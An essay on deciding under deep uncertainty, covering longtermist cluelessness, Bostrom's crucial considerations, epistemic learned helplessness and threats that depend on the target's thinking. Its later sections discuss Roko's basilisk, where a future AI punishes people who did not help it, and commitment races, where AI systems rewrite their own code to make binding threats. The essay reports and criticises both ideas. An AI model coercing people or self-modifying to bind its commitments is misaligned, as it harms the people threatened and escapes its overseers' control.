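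This view leads to two problems. Thorstad and Mogensen call the first decision paralysis. People are usually clueless about whether a choice will make the far future better or worse, so if most of the value lies there, it is unclear how they should choose anything. The second is demandingness. A proper estimate would have to cover so many possible futures that even deciding whether to get up would take several years.

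Gathering more evidence makes the second problem worse, and it doesn't solve the first, because gathering evidence also has unknown distant effects. The reasoner can't always assume that distant effects cancel out, though sometimes they do. Helping an elderly woman across the street may delay traffic and so change which children people conceive, but this is as likely to prevent the birth of a future dictator as to cause it. Getting up early is different because the reasoner has some reason to expect it to make her more productive, and some reason to think that this could matter later. The evidence is not evenly balanced, but she doesn't know how to weigh it.

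If she assigns exact probabilities anyway, her choice may depend on whether getting up early has a 10^−16 or a 10^−14 chance of averting a catastrophe, and nobody can tell such chances apart. She can't avoid this problem by ignoring probabilities below some threshold, since she can't tell which side of it they are on.

She could represent her uncertainty by a set of probability assignments. But if an act is permissible whenever at least one assignment favours it, she may do almost anything, including poison pigeons. If every assignment has to favour it, almost nothing is permissible. In the abstract of a separate paper, "Maximal Cluelessness", Andreas Mogensen also concludes that no compelling decision theory fits both longtermism and the depth of this uncertainty.

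Thorstad and Mogensen's solution is to ask how people should decide instead of what they should do. Someone with a billion dollars to donate should build detailed models of the long-term effects of many options. Someone with $500 should let a larger organization choose, or else gather a little evidence and use rough models. Someone deciding whether to get up should choose quickly, gathering no evidence and considering only short-term effects.

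They defend such heuristics, or simple rules that use only some of the information, partly because they save effort and partly because more information can lead to worse decisions. For example, someone can predict how many miles a car will last from its make and design. If she adds the driver's weight to her statistical model, the predictions will tend to get worse. The reason lies in a standard formula:

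expected error = irreducible error + bias² + variance

Bias is a tendency to predict too high or too low, and variance is how much the predictions change when she fits the model to new data. The driver's weight hardly reduces the bias, but it increases the variance by giving the model another chance to fit accidental patterns. Models of the far future need many more variables, and assumptions about things like the speed of space travel. They also can't be tested, because nobody has observed the long-term effects of getting up early.

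*Why expect “heuristics” to be robust to unknown unknowns?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that this formula is irrelevant if the model leaves out or misdescribes what matters most, and that people's intuitions about which methods work well are extremely unreliable when the far future is at stake. Both objections are strong, because a researcher can't check the rule of ignoring far futures against actual far futures the way she can check a simple model of cars against real cars.

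The argument from effort doesn't depend on simple rules being accurate, but it does assume that more thought would gain little. Suppose that either getting up or sleeping in will turn out better by a trillion future lives, and the reasoner has no idea which. If an hour's thought raised her chance of choosing correctly by one in a billion, it would save 1,000 lives on average. On longtermist assumptions, she should stay in bed and think. Thorstad and Mogensen count low stakes as a reason to decide quickly, but if the far future matters most, the stakes of getting up are not obviously low. They are right that she should decide quickly only if the hour of thought would bring almost no improvement. That is plausible for getting out of bed, but a laboratory technician who applied the same rule to a small leak could overlook the one ordinary-looking decision that mattered.

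### Considerations that keep reversing the answer

An hour's thought may also reverse the answer without making it more reliable. Bostrom (2014), in *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy*, compares this to a hiker who is working out how much water to carry when she discovers that her compass needle has come loose, which makes her earlier calculations about direction worthless. He calls a consideration crucial if it would overturn a person's conclusions about where to direct her efforts, and he uses the term "deliberation ladder" for a series of crucial considerations that point in opposite directions.

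Bostrom's example is whether to vote in a national election. A person should vote to put the better candidate in office, but one vote is very unlikely to matter. But the result would affect millions of people, so even a tiny chance of deciding it is worth a trip to the polling station. However, one vote can be decisive only if the election is close, which means about half the voters prefer the worse candidate. Unless the candidates are equally good, voters' judgement must then be poor. A voter may think her own judgement is better, until she remembers that most people think the same of theirs. Bostrom continues to a tenth step, changing the answer each time, and stops only because "we ran out of steam". A person following this argument would vote only if she stopped after an odd number of steps.

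A simple model shows how little the latest answer may be worth. Suppose each further step has a probability r of reversing the answer, independently of the other steps. The chance that the present answer agrees with the answer k steps later is

½ + ½(1 − 2r)^k

If r is 5%, the answer has an 80% chance of being the same five steps later. If r is 30%, the chance is 50.5%.

Bostrom compares the problem to chess and suggests a better default than the latest answer. A chess program looks some number of moves ahead, then scores the position with a simple formula that counts things like pieces, mobility and king safety. For someone trying to do the most good, he proposes the rule "maxipok", which is to maximize the probability of an OK outcome for humanity. This means reducing the risk of extinction and of other permanent failures to achieve a good future. He presents it as a rule of thumb that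 will sometimes be wrong.

Maxipok's main weakness is that nobody has seen how it turns out, whereas chess masters and computers have tuned their scoring formulas over many games. Bostrom observes that people pursuing ordinary aims, such as a healthy family and a successful career, seem less likely to run into crucial considerations, perhaps because billions of people have already pursued those aims. A short limit with a familiar rule of thumb is therefore safest in ordinary life, where long ladders are rare anyway.

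Stopping early can also leave out the most important step. Another of Bostrom's ladders is about whether to fund nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at a tiny scale. The first step is the benefits for medicine and clean energy, and the second is the risk that terrorists could use the technology to create weapons of mass destruction. A funder who stopped after the first step would miss this risk. Later steps, such as the argument that an early start leaves more time to prepare for the dangers, are less certain, but she can't know in advance which step is the last one worth considering.

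### Arguments that are hard to check

Some lines of argument keep reversing because the reasoner can't tell good arguments from bad. In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2019, first published in 2013), Scott Alexander recalls reading Immanuel Velikovsky, who proposed a radical revision of ancient history. The book seemed obviously correct to him, and so did the rebuttals, and then the rebuttals to the rebuttals. He stopped going back and forth after reading other writers like Velikovsky, who all seemed to have proved their theories even though the theories contradicted one another. Most of them had to be wrong, so he concluded that his sense of conviction was worthless on this subject. He now accepts what professors of archaeology believe and refuses to let a clever argument change his mind.

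He calls this policy epistemic learned helplessness and defends it by Bayes' rule. Suppose a strange theory has a 1% chance of being true, and that he would find the case for it convincing 95% of the time if it were true and 90% of the time if it were false. After a convincing argument, the chance that it is true is

0.01 × 0.95 / (0.01 × 0.95 + 0.99 × 0.90)

which is about 1.1%. He has learned almost nothing, and would learn little more from another month of reading. If he were an expert whom only 5% of false theories could convince, the chance would rise to 16%.

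This supports a proposal from an online discussion of thought experiments and Pascal's mugging. A participant argued that failing to find an error in an argument isn't a good enough reason to accept it. The argument should also be structured so that a reader would expect to find an error if there were one. Mathematical proofs have this structure, since even a simple machine can check them step by step. If only one false argument in 1,000 survived such a check, the probability in the example would rise to 91%.

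Few arguments about history, medicine or ethics can meet that standard. The case that smoking causes lung cancer rests on many studies, each with possible flaws, and no short check would have settled it. People who can't check an argument themselves can leave it to someone with more time, as Thorstad and Mogensen recommend for the $500 donation. Alexander cites doctors, who wait for repeated studies and rely on institutions to filter them.

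But this policy protects conventional beliefs whether or not they are true. Alexander notes that in some circles "astrology doesn't work" is the claim that sounds weird. A law student who commented on his essay had researched the history of eugenics and found very convincing arguments for compulsory sterilization. When the US Supreme Court upheld a sterilization law in *Buck v. Bell*, only one justice dissented, and he gave no reasons. The student wondered whether the dissenter had just been lucky. Resisting the arguments was right in that case, but a judge who deferred to respected opinion would have joined the majority.

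Alexander accepts that people without this helplessness are more likely to become terrorists or followers of Velikovsky, but he thinks only they can discover that something basic is wrong and persuade others to consider it. The policy therefore works better if most people follow it than if everyone does. An individual loses little by leaving ancient history to the experts, but if the experts also refused to be persuaded by any new argument, nobody would correct their mistakes.

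### Threats that depend on the target's thinking

Sometimes thinking is dangerous even if the reasoner makes no mistakes. Thorstad and Mogensen retell a case that Derek Parfit took from the economist Thomas Schelling. A robber orders a man to open his safe and threatens to kill his children if he refuses. If the man could make himself temporarily mad, it would be rational to do so. He would no longer respond to threats, so the robber couldn't coerce him. He also wouldn't note down the number of the robber's car, so the robber would have no need to kill him as a witness.

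LessWrong's *Roko's basilisk* describes an extreme version that a forum user named Roko posted in 2010. It relies on decision theories in which an agent considers that others can predict its choices. Suppose Alice knows the exact program of Bob, an agent who will exist only after she has acted. Bob's program will do things she likes if she has left him a large sum of money and things she dislikes if she hasn't. Alice then seems to have a reason to pay someone who doesn't yet exist. If she had never studied his program, the threat couldn't have influenced her, and Bob would have had no reason to make it.

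Roko suggested that a powerful future AI might similarly punish people who had known about threats to humanity's survival but hadn't given all their spare income to reduce them. He thought it would especially target people who had considered this argument. The argument is named after the basilisk, a legendary reptile that kills with a glance. *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko’s basilisk* points out that Roko meant the argument as a reason not to build such an AI, and that the forum's users generally rejected it.

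Yudkowsky, who had founded the forum, responded with a cap on this line of thought, telling readers not to think about distant blackmailers in enough detail to give them a motive. He then deleted the post and banned the subject for several years. In 2014 he explained why he thought the threat would fail anyway. Once the AI exists, punishing people uses resources and can't change what they did, so the AI would prefer to be believed without having to carry out the threat. Also, nobody knows enough about such an AI to be in Alice's position.

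If those objections are right, the cap prevents little, and it can do harm by stopping a person who has understood the threat but not yet the objections. Roko reported that one person had terrible nightmares about the idea. The ban also drew attention to the argument and kept the forum's users from explaining that they didn't believe it. Yudkowsky's other suggestion, to ignore all blackmail of this kind while still accepting deals that benefit both sides, seems better. Like a policy of refusing muggers, it removes the motive for the threat, however much the target thinks about it.

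Policies of this kind can conflict. Daniel Kokotajlo's *The Commitment Races problem* (2019) begins with the game of Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws out his steering wheel wins, because the other driver then has to swerve. Each therefore wants to commit before he learns what the other has done. A driver who thinks longer may discover that the other has already committed, and have to swerve. But if both commit without knowing that the other has, they crash.

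The strength of this pressure depends on the stakes. Suppose winning is worth 1, swerving alone −1, a crash −100, and a draw 0. Suppose also that two drivers who keep thinking will agree to a draw. If there is a chance p that the other driver has already committed, committing blindly is worth (1 − p) − 100p, while waiting is worth −p. Committing is better only if p is below 1%, so careful drivers would seldom throw out the wheel, but a driver who underestimates p may.

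Kokotajlo worries about AI systems that could bind themselves by changing their own code. In his example, two of them commit early to punishing anyone who makes unfair demands, but they define fairness differently. Suppose they have €100 to divide, and one of them can't use more than €50. The Nash bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of their gains, gives each €50. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each the same fraction of the most it could get, so the one with the €50 limit gets €33 and the other gets €67. If each insists on the rule that favours it, their demands add up to €117, and they fight.

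One objection is that intelligent agents would foresee this. Kokotajlo replies that the race pushes them to commit before they are wise enough. Another objection is that costly fights and threats are rare among people today. He answers that an AI could make more credible and more devastating commitments, and that people do fight when no one keeps order. A third is that an agent so easily rushed would also fall for other foolish arguments, and so be harmless. He says only that he hopes so. He is not certain that the problem is serious.

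*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) originally argued that a superintelligent AI could avoid such pressure by not simulating the other side until it had made its own commitment. Its author later found a potentially fatal flaw, and now claims only that the proposal might keep a small overlap between two sides' demands from leading to disaster. An agent that doesn't look at the other side can't yield to its threats, but it also can't discover that their demands are incompatible.

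Before refusing to think about a threat, a reasoner should ask whether the harm would also happen to someone who had never heard the threat. If a doctor warns her that she will lose a foot unless she stops smoking, her foot is in danger whether or not she listens. If the other driver in a game of chicken has already thrown out his steering wheel, he can't turn away whether or not she knows it, so she should look up and swerve.
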